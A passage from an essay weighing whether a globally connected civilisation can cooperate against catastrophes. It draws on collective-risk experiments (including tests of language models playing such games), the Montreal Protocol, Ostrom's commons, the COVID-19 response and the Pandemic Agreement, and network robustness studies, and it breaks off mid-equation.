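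Real players also have to consider that the others might pay more than their share. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, worked out every equilibrium of this game, meaning every set of contributions where no player would gain by changing only her own. At any risk below 100%, one equilibrium is for nobody to pay. In all the others, the group collects exactly €120 and nobody pays more than €40 multiplied by the risk, or €36 at a risk of 90%.

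That allows very unequal arrangements. Four players could pay €30 each while the other two pay nothing. The four would keep €10 each, which is better than the €4 each could expect by dropping out, and the two free riders would keep all €40. Every player wants the group to reach €120, but each would also like to be one of the two who pay nothing. If three or four players hold out for that, the group fails.

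This is the critics' argument about competing goals in its simplest form. The players have the same information, agree about the danger and have more than enough money to prevent it. A more intelligent group would calculate the same payoffs. To do better, its members would need a reason to expect the others to pay and a way to decide how much each should pay.

### What pledges change

Proponents of the global brain can object that Milinski's players had no chance to talk, whereas people on a communication network do. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) support this objection in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reports a very similar game played at the University of Western Australia. Twice during the game, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual contribution. The pledges were not binding, but nine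 of the ten groups that knew the target reached it, compared with five of ten in Milinski's experiment at 90% risk.

The two experiments also differ in that Hurlstone's players were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money if they missed the target, instead of having a 90% chance of losing all of it. The average loss is the same, but players might treat the two differently. A cleaner comparison comes from an earlier experiment by Tavoni and others, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe. For the first three rounds, the software made three players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing, so half the group was much richer when players began choosing how much to pay. Without communication, the rich players went on paying much less than the poor ones. When players could make pledges, the rich ones signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor ones believed them, and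 groups avoided the loss much more often.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication led to better results even in culturally mixed groups, mainly because cooperative players kept going when their group fell behind. Genuine free riders ignored it. A network could therefore help a group of mostly willing people a great deal, but it would need something stronger than messages if the unwilling ones controlled a large share of the resources.

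### When nobody knows how much is enough

In all these games the players knew the target, but people facing a real threat seldom know exactly how much they must do to avert it. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, and his colleague Astrid Dannenberg tested how much this difference matters.

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy and contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost a much larger sum. The students first announced a target for the group and a personal pledge, neither binding, and then decided what to contribute.

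Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips and that missing the target would cost each member €15. A second set knew the target, but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. A third knew the loss, but knew only that the target would be between 100 and 200 chips. A fourth knew only the two ranges. A spinning wheel set the unknown numbers after everyone had contributed.

| What the group knew | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
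|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Target only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the target was disastrous. Groups that did not know the target proposed and pledged more than the others, yet contributed about half as much. When the target was known, 98% of students contributed at least what they had pledged. Two students contributed far less than they had pledged, and each caused their group to miss the target.

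The reason is that a known target makes every player's contribution decisive. If ten players have agreed on 15 chips each and one of them holds back a single expensive chip, she saves €1 and loses €15. When the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. To the player who buys it, the chip is worth

0.01 × €15 + €0.05 = €0.20,

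and it costs her €1. It is worth €0.20 to each of the other nine as well, or €2 to the whole group. The group should buy the chip, but no individual should.

The same calculation shows how precise a forecast has to be. If the target lies in a range *W* chips wide, each chip within that range is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds the €1 price only if *W* is less than about 16. So a group should be able to cooperate if it knows the target is between 145 and 155, but should fail if it knows only that the target is between 140 and 160.

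In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg call this boundary the dividing line and report that behaviour changed sharply around it. Hurlstone and colleagues report that no group avoided the loss when the range was 100–200, 135–165 or 140–160, but four out of ten did when it was 145–155.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that steady improvements in science will steadily improve cooperation. Scientists could narrow the range from 100 chips to 20 without changing what people do.

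Real forecasts might improve over time, but those in that experiment did not improve during play. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore told some of their groups at first only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, an unexpected warning narrowed this to $84–156 for some groups and $108–132 for others. Groups that received no warning had an average 42% chance of avoiding the loss. Those given the wider range averaged 38%, and those given the narrower range averaged 61%. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 42% and 61% could be due to chance, but it fits the earlier pattern.

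Even the precise warning did not make people careful. A total of $132, or $22 per player, would have guaranteed safety. Most groups aimed for about $120, or $20 per player, which saved each player $2 but left an even chance of disaster. Only two of the ten groups reached $132.

A global brain's forecasts would help most if they located the threshold. Telling governments exactly how much more carbon dioxide would start an ice sheet's collapse might change a great deal, while telling them exactly how much damage the collapse would do might change very little. Barrett and Dannenberg think uncertainty about the threshold is largely irreducible for the climate, and the surest way to find a threshold is to get close to it, when it may be too late to stop. Asteroid defence is easier in this respect because engineers can at least estimate how hard they have to push the asteroid.

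The experiments are better evidence about which features of a problem make cooperation hard than about how often governments would fail. The players were mostly students with a few tens of euros or dollars at stake, and they were equally powerful and could not punish anyone. Governments differ enormously in wealth and can spend years negotiating penalties.

### The best effort, the total and the weakest link

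Another such feature is whose efforts count. Barrett divides public goods into three kinds in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), and organises the book *Why cooperate* around the same division. Suppose three countries put 8, 5 and 1 units of effort into some form of protection. If only the best effort counts, everyone gets 8 units of protection. If the total counts, everyone gets 14. If the protection is only as good as its weakest link, everyone gets 1.

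Deflecting an asteroid is a best-effort good, because one successful mission is enough. So is inventing a vaccine. The March of Dimes, an American charity, paid for the research behind both main polio vaccines, which the whole world now uses. Making enough doses and sharing them out is a different and harder problem.

Limiting climate change depends on total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the atmosphere whether it comes from Texas or Bavaria, so each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit. Not every country has to take part, however. A review of *Why Cooperate* points out that the world could limit climate change without the help of Monaco and Montenegro, which emit very little.

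Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. The incentives are still often fairly good, since no country can free-ride when eradication requires all of them. Once every other country has got rid of the disease, the last one has a strong reason to do the same, because it can then stop vaccinating too.

Smallpox shows that this can be a very good bargain and that people can still come close to missing it. The task force's report puts the benefits of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, in 1967 dollars. Discounted at 3% a year, those benefits are worth $45 billion, or 459 times the $98 million that the programme received in international assistance. That ratio overstates the return, because the countries that still had smallpox paid about two-thirds of the cost themselves. Counting their share lowers it to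 roughly 150, which is still very high. Even so, rich countries gave so little beyond their compulsory contributions that the programme nearly failed.

The weakest link may also be unable, rather than unwilling, to help. The report suggests that eradicating smallpox may have depended on a pause in Sudan's civil war, which the World Health Organization had no power to arrange. The campaign to eradicate yellow fever ended when scientists discovered that monkeys carried the disease, a problem that no agreement between governments could have solved.

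Whether a networked civilisation can cooperate is therefore too broad a question. A civilisation with one rich and competent member and many selfish ones could have excellent asteroid defences but still have smallpox and a worsening climate. Vision of Earth, a website about humanity's future, likewise proposes sorting existential risks by how much cooperation each requires. The kind of public good needed can also change as a threat develops. Deflecting a large asteroid discovered decades ahead takes only one capable country, but if the asteroid breaks up and the pieces threaten several continents, relief work will depend on the total effort of all countries.

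### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

Barrett (1999) writes that in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". But countries meet repeatedly and can write agreements that change the game, so this result does not rule out the global brain as a defence against catastrophe.

The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Refrigerators and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Every country would benefit from a worldwide ban, but each might prefer that the others stopped making CFCs while it kept its own factories open. The protocol's members therefore restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined.

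Suppose, for example, that giving up CFCs costs a country $3 billion a year and that its own share of the benefit is $1 billion. Without trade restrictions, it is $2 billion a year better off outside the treaty. Suppose also that the restrictions would cost an outsider $5 billion a year if every other country had joined, and proportionally less if fewer had. Once 40% of the others have joined, the restrictions cost the country 0.4 × $5 billion = $2 billion, which cancels its gain from staying out. If any more join, it is better off joining too.

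Below 40%, a country still does better by staying out, so the outcomes in which no country joins and every country joins are both stable. The countries now have a coordination problem, like the groups in Magdeburg that knew their target and nearly always reached it.

Restrictions alone would have been hard on poor countries, which had less to gain because the ozone layer thins most towards the poles and people with pale skin suffer most from the extra ultraviolet light. In 1990 the members agreed to pay developing countries for the additional costs of complying. Together, the payments and the restrictions brought in nearly every country. The task force reported that by 2006 countries were eliminating almost 100 ozone-destroying chemicals. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world is expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

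This case deserves more weight than critics of international cooperation usually give it. Countries dealt with a worldwide danger that nobody could see, even though each had a reason to free-ride and there was no world government. The members enforce the trade restrictions themselves.

However, diplomats had to create this order by designing a treaty under which countries would not benefit from cheating, and other diplomats have tried to do the same and failed. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions but gave them little reason to join or comply. The United States never ratified it, and the other members went ahead without penalising it.

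Barrett argues that a threat must be severe enough to matter and credible, meaning that the countries making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each credibly threaten to start polluting again, but if 190 countries share an atmosphere, polluting again to punish one of them mostly hurts the other 189. Trade restrictions avoid this problem when they cover a few chemicals, and Barrett counts the ozone layer among the relatively easy cases. Refusing to trade in everything made with fossil fuels is much harder.

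### Commons that people manage themselves

Some of the optimists' best evidence comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who collected cases in which people sharing a pasture or a fishery had made their own rules and kept the resource going, sometimes for centuries. Many economists had assumed that the users would ruin such a resource unless a government took control or somebody owned it. Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics for her work in 2009.

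In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade any villager to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check because everyone could see how much hay a neighbour had, and it stopped villagers from buying extra cows in spring and fattening them on the village's grass. Around Valencia, in Spain, farmers shared scarce irrigation water and settled disputes in a weekly court whose judges they elected from among themselves.

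Ostrom also studied failures, including Turkish fisheries where the fishers never managed to limit the catch. The successful communities tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, a say in changing those rules, people who watched for cheating, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. Little of this required a central ruler. These arrangements are probably the closest real-life equivalent to the cooperative self-organisation that Heylighen describes.

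A communication network could remove some of the obstacles to cooperation. Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, concludes that people cooperate more when they get better and faster public information about who is cooperating. Satellites that measure each country's methane leaks, for example, let countries check on one another.

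The penalties villagers use to protect a shared pasture are harder to copy between countries. A village can ban a persistent cheat from its pasture, but nobody can ban a country from enjoying a stable climate or an Earth without asteroid impacts. Countries can't withhold the ozone layer's protection from each other either, but they can withhold trade, so the Montreal Protocol made trade depend on helping to protect the ozone layer. Villagers also meet constantly and expect to do so for the rest of their lives, which gives them many more chances to penalise cheats than strangers have when they face a threat only once.

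### Language models in the same game

The network now includes AI agents, and Huynh and colleagues had them play Milinski's game. They tested five commercial language models, each from a different company, in 3,950 games during 2026. In one set of games, six copies of the same model played together at eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Games that reached the target | Average paid per player at zero risk | Average winnings per player (best possible: 25.5) |
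|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 | 5.0 |

Three of the models reached the target in nearly every game, which looks much better than the human record. But four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and the money could do no good. Apart from Grok 4.20, which usually overpaid, the models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. They seem to have been dividing the target amount among the players out of habit.

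In separate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which plan would earn more at a given risk, so an inability to work out the odds does not explain why their contributions hardly changed. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own winnings mattered, most paid much less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from paying little at 10% risk to paying a full share at 90%.

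A habit of paying your share is useful in a disaster, perhaps more useful than careful reasoning about whether to pay, but it fails easily. Qwen3-235B typically paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always missed the target by a small amount. Groups of six Gemini players never failed, but when a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because the others paid exactly enough and left no margin. Grok usually wasted money by overpaying, but when one Grok player joined five Qwen players, its extra payments covered the shortfall in most games.

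Competition between models could make matters worse. An agent that contributes less than the rest of its group earns more than they do, whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues simulated what would happen if agents copied the models that earned more. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk the groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the models had been chosen at random. In a population of thirty, mixed at random into different groups, copying favoured Gemini at both 50% and 90% risk. Imitating success can therefore spread cooperation or undermine it, depending on whom the agents are compared with.

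The models in these experiments were mostly small, cheap ones of the kind a company might run in large numbers. Stronger models may behave differently, though not necessarily better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length become free riders in public goods games. That fits the arithmetic at the start of this section, since an agent that reasons carefully about its own winnings and expects little from the others will keep its money.

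Artificial agents that act for people might still help them cooperate. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who delegated their decisions in the collective-risk game to such agents succeeded more often than people who played for themselves. An agent with instructions set in advance can't abandon them out of fear late in the game, but it will also keep following them if the other players stop contributing.

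## The COVID-19 pandemic: shared knowledge and divided action

The players in those games risked a few tens of euros, whereas the COVID-19 pandemic threatened nearly everyone on Earth. It is the closest thing we have to a full trial of a connected civilisation, but it hardly tested the last step of the response chain, continuing to work under damage. The disease probably killed less than 1% of the people it infected, so most nurses and lorry drivers kept going to work. The Internet also coped when offices and schools moved online. A disease that killed a third of the people it infected would test this step much more severely.

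### Two weeks without a published genome

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed clusters of patients with an unusual pneumonia and sent samples to commercial laboratories. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, reconstructs the following weeks from interviews, documents and recordings of World Health Organization (WHO) meetings. By 27 December, one company had sequenced most of the genome of a new virus that resembled SARS. A team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced all of it by 2 January, and three more laboratories had done so by 5 January.

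The detection was very fast, but the rest of the world knew nothing about it. China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release and ensure consistent results. Meanwhile, scientists in Thailand found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan and had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

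Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai ended the wait for the coronavirus genome by publishing its sequence before the authorities did, on a website where researchers share information about pathogens. Holmes and Zhang's post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), is dated 10 January, though the Associated Press puts it a day later. Government laboratories then hurried to publish their own sequences.

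Heylighen could fairly claim this episode as support, since one laboratory acting on its own judgement did more for the world than the authority in charge. But the laboratories already had the means to publish, and their government told them not to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that as early as 6 January, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus.

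The WHO could do little about it. International law obliges countries to report outbreaks, but the WHO has no power to enforce this. Its officials complained in private that they were getting information only 15 minutes before it appeared on Chinese state television. In public they praised China's openness, most likely in the hope of getting more information.

### The lost month

The WHO declared a global emergency on 30 January. By then the outbreak was 100 to 200 times as large as on 2 January, according to figures that China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention later calculated. That is about seven doublings in 28 days, or one every four days. At that rate, the outbreak grew about fourfold in the roughly eight days between the Wuhan team's decoding of the genome and Zhang's publication.

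After 30 January, governments had much less excuse for not knowing about the threat. *COVID-19* (2021), the report of the Independent Panel set up by the WHO, found "gaps and failings at every critical juncture". Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the Panel as calling February 2020 "a lost month", when governments could and should have acted to contain the virus. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows 128-fold in four weeks. If the virus spread at roughly that rate, the delay after 30 January did far more damage than the delay in publishing the genome.

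Some governments did use the time. South Korea and the United States had access to the same viral genome and WHO bulletins, and both confirmed their first cases around 20 January. South Korea had approved a commercial test by 4 February, and by mid-March it had tested about a quarter of a million people, several times as many as the United States, which has over six times the population.

The global connections that spread the warning about the virus also spread the virus itself. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, used a model of worldwide travel to estimate the effect of China's closure of Wuhan on 23 January. The closure delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because infected travellers had already reached other cities. It helped other countries more, cutting their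 imported cases by nearly 80% until mid-February. But in the model, even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China had only a modest effect on the epidemic unless transmission within communities also fell by at least half.

If cases double every four days, a country that keeps out 90% of infected travellers starts with a tenth as many cases, and its outbreak takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 days, to make up the difference. Keeping out 99% delays the outbreak by about 27 days. Closing a border therefore helps only if the government uses the delay to do something else, such as set up testing.

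### Three days to design a vaccine

Once Zhang had published the genome, scientists responded about as well as any proponent of the global brain could ask. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine by 13 January, without a sample of the virus. They could do this because researchers had spent years learning to hold a coronavirus's spike protein, which it uses to enter cells, in the right shape for a vaccine. Zhang's group described the genome in a preprint, a paper shared before other experts have reviewed it (Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), *Complete genome characterisation of a novel coronavirus*). Thousands of other preprints followed.

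The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech announced the results of their large trial in November, and a British hospital gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December. The fastest development of any earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

Designing the vaccine took only a few days of those eleven months. Most of the rest went on trials and manufacturing. Companies saved time by building production lines before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They could take this financial risk because a few governments had paid for development or promised to buy the doses, so even the network's greatest success depended on public money.

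Some discoveries could be put to use with much less cooperation. In June 2020 a British trial called RECOVERY reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals around the world already had the drug, so doctors could start using it almost immediately, without anyone having to negotiate or any government having to give something up.

False results spread through the same channels. In November 2020 an Egyptian team claimed in a preprint that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. Other researchers found serious problems with the data, and the website withdrew the preprint in July 2021, but by then many doctors had prescribed the drug. Larger trials found little or no benefit. Some of the most damaging falsehoods came from people in power. Medical Xpress (2021) reports the Panel's finding that leaders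 who denied the science eroded public trust in health measures.

### Who got the doses

For most of 2021 there were not enough vaccine doses, and unlike a genome sequence, which anyone can copy for free, each dose could go to only one person.

Governments had begun competing for doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. If each candidate independently has a 50% chance of success, a government that orders enough for its whole population from one manufacturer has a 50% chance of getting a working vaccine. Ordering the same amount from each of five manufacturers raises the chance to 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Over-ordering was therefore sensible for any country that could afford it, and Canada reserved enough to vaccinate its population about five times over. But most of the leading candidates worked, so rich countries had far more doses on order than they needed, and they were first in line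 to receive them.

COVAX was an international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines. If every country bought through one pool, the pool could back many candidate vaccines, and all the members would share whichever ones succeeded. Many rich countries joined, but they also made their own deals with manufacturers.

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, blame the shortfall on some countries obtaining a larger share of the supply, manufacturers not meeting their contracts with COVAX, and unpredictable deliveries, sometimes of doses that were about to expire.

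Export bans made the shortage worse. COVAX relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and in spring 2021 the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports while hospitals in Delhi were running out of oxygen. It did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Rich countries also restricted exports, with less excuse. Germany restricted exports of protective equipment in March 2020 while Italy was asking its neighbours for help. A year later, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 vaccine doses to Australia.

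Watson and colleagues estimated how many lives the vaccines saved in the year to 8 December 2021. They fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries, leaving out China, and then ran it again without vaccines. Because many countries record only some of their deaths, the main estimate uses excess deaths, or deaths above those expected in a normal year. The researchers also estimated how many more lives the vaccines could have saved if more people had received them in countries that missed either of two targets for the end of 2021. COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the poorer countries it served, and the WHO aimed to vaccinate 40% in every country.

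| Countries | People fully vaccinated | Deaths averted | Extra deaths averted at COVAX's 20% target | Extra deaths averted at the WHO's 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 68.8% | 8.0 million | – | about 20 |
| Upper-middle-income | 50.1% | 4.2 million | – | 51,000 |
| Lower-middle-income | 29.8% | 7.4 million | 76,000 | 348,000 |
| Low-income | 3.6% | 180,000 | 82,000 | 200,000 |
| World, without China | 38.3% | 19.8 million | 157,000 | 599,000 |

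In low-income countries, meeting the WHO's target would have more than doubled the number of lives that vaccines saved. Worldwide, it would have added only 3%, or 599,000 lives, to the 19.8 million saved. On these figures, having vaccines at all saved far more lives than meeting the target would have added, which is a strong point in favour of the network.

The estimate of 19.8 million is probably too high. Watson and colleagues assumed that the virus would have spread just as easily without vaccines, but people would surely have been more careful if they had seen many more neighbours dying. An estimate that uses only officially reported COVID-19 deaths is 14.4 million.

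The 599,000 figure, on the other hand, probably understates the harm done by unequal distribution. The model adds extra doses on the same timeline as the real ones, so a country that got most of its vaccines late still gets most of them late. It also stops at 40% coverage, far below the level in rich countries. Strictly speaking, the model doesn't estimate the effect of fairer sharing, because it gives poorer countries more doses without taking any from richer ones. But rich countries were by then vaccinating children and giving boosters, and sending some of those doses to unvaccinated old people elsewhere would probably have saved lives on balance.

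### How rival powers eradicated smallpox

Governments had cooperated much better against smallpox during the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the WHO's intensified campaign from 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

They managed this with paper forms and telegrams. In 1967 countries reported about 130,000 cases, but the true number was probably over 10 million. Health workers looked for the unreported cases by going from village to village with a photograph of a child with smallpox and asking whether anyone had seen something similar. When they found a case, they vaccinated the people around the patient, which often made it unnecessary to vaccinate the whole population.

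The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on eradicating smallpox because neither had to give up anything scarce. Both had already eliminated the disease at home, but they could stop vaccinating their own people only once every other country had eliminated it too. The Soviet Union could produce vaccine in large quantities and donated over a billion doses. In 2021, by contrast, COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, and a government that sent doses abroad had to explain to its own voters why they were still waiting.

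Smallpox was also easier to eradicate. A vaccine had existed since 1796, almost every patient had an obvious rash, and the virus had no animal hosts. The COVID-19 virus can spread before people feel ill, and it infects deer and mink, so no agreement could have eradicated it. Even so, the smallpox campaign is good evidence that rivals don't need fast communications to cooperate if the deal benefits both.

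### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations. The day before, 124 countries had voted for it in committee, with none against and 11 abstentions, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The abstainers included Russia, Italy and Poland (IISD, 2025). The United States took no part in the final talks because President Trump had decided to leave the WHO. BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reports that the pact will not bind the country once it has left.

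The agreement's main promise is meant to address the problem COVAX had. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would offer the WHO 20% of its vaccines, tests and treatments as it made them, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. A fifth of the roughly 11 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses made in 2021 would be about 2.2 billion, slightly more than COVAX's target, but the rule would cover only manufacturers that had signed up.

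Governments promised less about their own behaviour. In the treaty text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), they "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures proportionate and temporary, and agree they "should avoid" needlessly large stockpiles. India could probably have stopped its vaccine exports in 2021 without breaking either provision.

No country can sign the agreement until the WHO's members adopt an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, which will set out what countries must share about dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. Members were due to consider the annex in May 2026, but negotiators needed more time. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports "significant progress", with three more rounds planned for early 2027 and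 a new deadline of May 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The WHO's tobacco treaty took effect about two years after it was adopted. At the same pace from May 2027, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in 2029, nine years after the virus's genome was published.

The main dispute is about who may access a pathogen's genetic sequence, and on what terms. Developed countries want people to be able to download sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that nobody could then tell which companies had used their data, or make those companies share the benefits. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an alternative from African countries, under which samples and data would stay with the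 country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting that country's terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

Both positions make sense in light of the pandemic. Zhang published his sequence for anyone to use, and Moderna had a vaccine design within days. Negotiating contracts first might have delayed the vaccine, though companies could sign standard contracts before an outbreak. But sharing information freely has sometimes hurt the countries that did it. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments quickly banned flights from the region. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO, because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia might not be able to afford.

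A failure to share doses in one pandemic can therefore slow detection in the next. So the negotiators may be right to take the terms seriously, but they are taking a long time. In September 2026 they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush.

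### An immature brain or conflicting interests

Proponents can reply that the global brain was still immature in 2020. Ministries could stop parts of it from sharing information, and the WHO could only ask them not to. On this view, the vaccines show what the global brain could do even then, and the failures will end as it matures.

That is a reasonable explanation for the withheld genome. Sequencing has become cheaper and more widespread, so a government would probably find it harder to keep a new virus secret today. But it is a poor explanation for why many governments did not act in February 2020, when they had the information. It hardly explains the vaccine shortage either, because everyone already knew which countries had no doses and better communication would only have repeated this.

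Proponents could answer that maturity also means settling conflicts of interest, which Heylighen expects the global brain to help with. But if every failure to cooperate is put down to immaturity, no failure could count against the theory. A fairer test is whether countries cooperate more as their communications improve. Communications were much better in 2021 than in 1967, but governments did not find it easier to share vaccines. Two diseases can't establish a trend, especially two as different as these, but proponents need some evidence that better communications do increase cooperation.

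Critics go too far, though, if they say that speed of thought was never lacking. If a COVID-19 vaccine had taken as long as the one for mumps, millions more people would have died. For some diseases, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. Researchers have known the genome of HIV since 1985 and have had plenty of money and motivation, but they still don't have a vaccine. The critics are mostly right about COVID-19 from the end of January 2020 onwards, but the next pandemic could be caused by a virus more like HIV.

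## Failures that spread through the network itself

The last task in the response chain is to keep working under damage, which the pandemic barely tested. A global brain would have to think with whatever part was still running. The size of that part would depend on how the brain's pieces are connected.

### Hubs

Network scientists often compare random networks with scale-free ones. In a random network, chance decides which nodes (points) are linked, and most nodes have roughly the average number of links. In a scale-free network, most nodes have only a few links, while a few hubs have a great many. The number of links per node follows a power law. In the standard model, nodes with ten times as many links are a thousand times rarer. If the average is four links, about one node in 8,000 has exactly 40, whereas a random network would practically never contain such a node.

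Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), simulated both kinds of network with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random didn't change the average distance between the remaining nodes, because a node picked at random probably has few links, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. On a map of the Internet, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random also left the average distance unchanged, while removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. When about 3% were removed this way, the network began to break into disconnected pieces.

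Hubs form in this model because new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Heylighen's learning web, in which links strengthen with use, would probably produce hubs in much the same way. So a network with nobody in charge can still depend on its hubs, and damage to them can disable the rest of the network.

Natural events, as well as enemies, can cause this damage. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describe a study that mapped active volcanoes alongside the places where the world's transport and manufacturing are most concentrated. Even a fairly small eruption near one of those places could do harm worldwide.

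Researchers disagree about how common scale-free networks are. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 network datasets. Only 4% met their strictest standard for a power law, and 52% met the loosest. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that looking for a perfect power law in real data is like expecting Newton's laws to look as tidy on Earth, where there is friction, as in empty space. When they allowed departures from a pure power law, 49% of the undirected networks in their own collection qualified as scale-free, although they admit that their cut-off was arbitrary. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) also supports the view that scale-free networks are not rare, using a method from the physics of phase changes.

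Much of this dispute is about what to call a power law. Whether traffic has to pass through the hubs matters more for a network's survival, and the number of links per node doesn't determine this. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, drew several networks with exactly the same distribution of links across their nodes. In one, the best-connected nodes held everything together, while in another they sat at the edge, where removing them would cut off only their own neighbours.

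The real Internet is much closer to the second design. A router can handle only so much traffic, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Internet providers therefore use fast routers with few links for their long-distance backbones, and put the routers with many links near customers. Doyle and colleagues calculated that the realistic design could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as the one built around hubs.

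Providers who only wanted to move data cheaply built a backbone with no critical hub, which supports the optimists. But the internet also depends on things that a map of routers doesn't show. Much of the web now runs in the data centres of a few cloud companies, and routers need electricity.

### Networks that need each other

The effect of such dependence can be calculated. Start with a single random network in which each node has on average *k* links. Some accident destroys part of it and leaves a share *p* of the nodes intact. An intact node is still useful only if it can reach the main group of working nodes. Call the share of all nodes in that group *P*. A node has on average *kP* links to the group, and the chance that it has none at all is exp(−*kP*). So

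P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

As *p* falls, *P* shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at *p* = 1/*k*. If *k* is 4, *P* reaches zero when the network has lost 75% of its nodes.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, added a second network. Think of power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer gets its electricity from that station, so if either fails they both do. To keep working, the pair needs a link to the main group in both networks, which squares the bracket:

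P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

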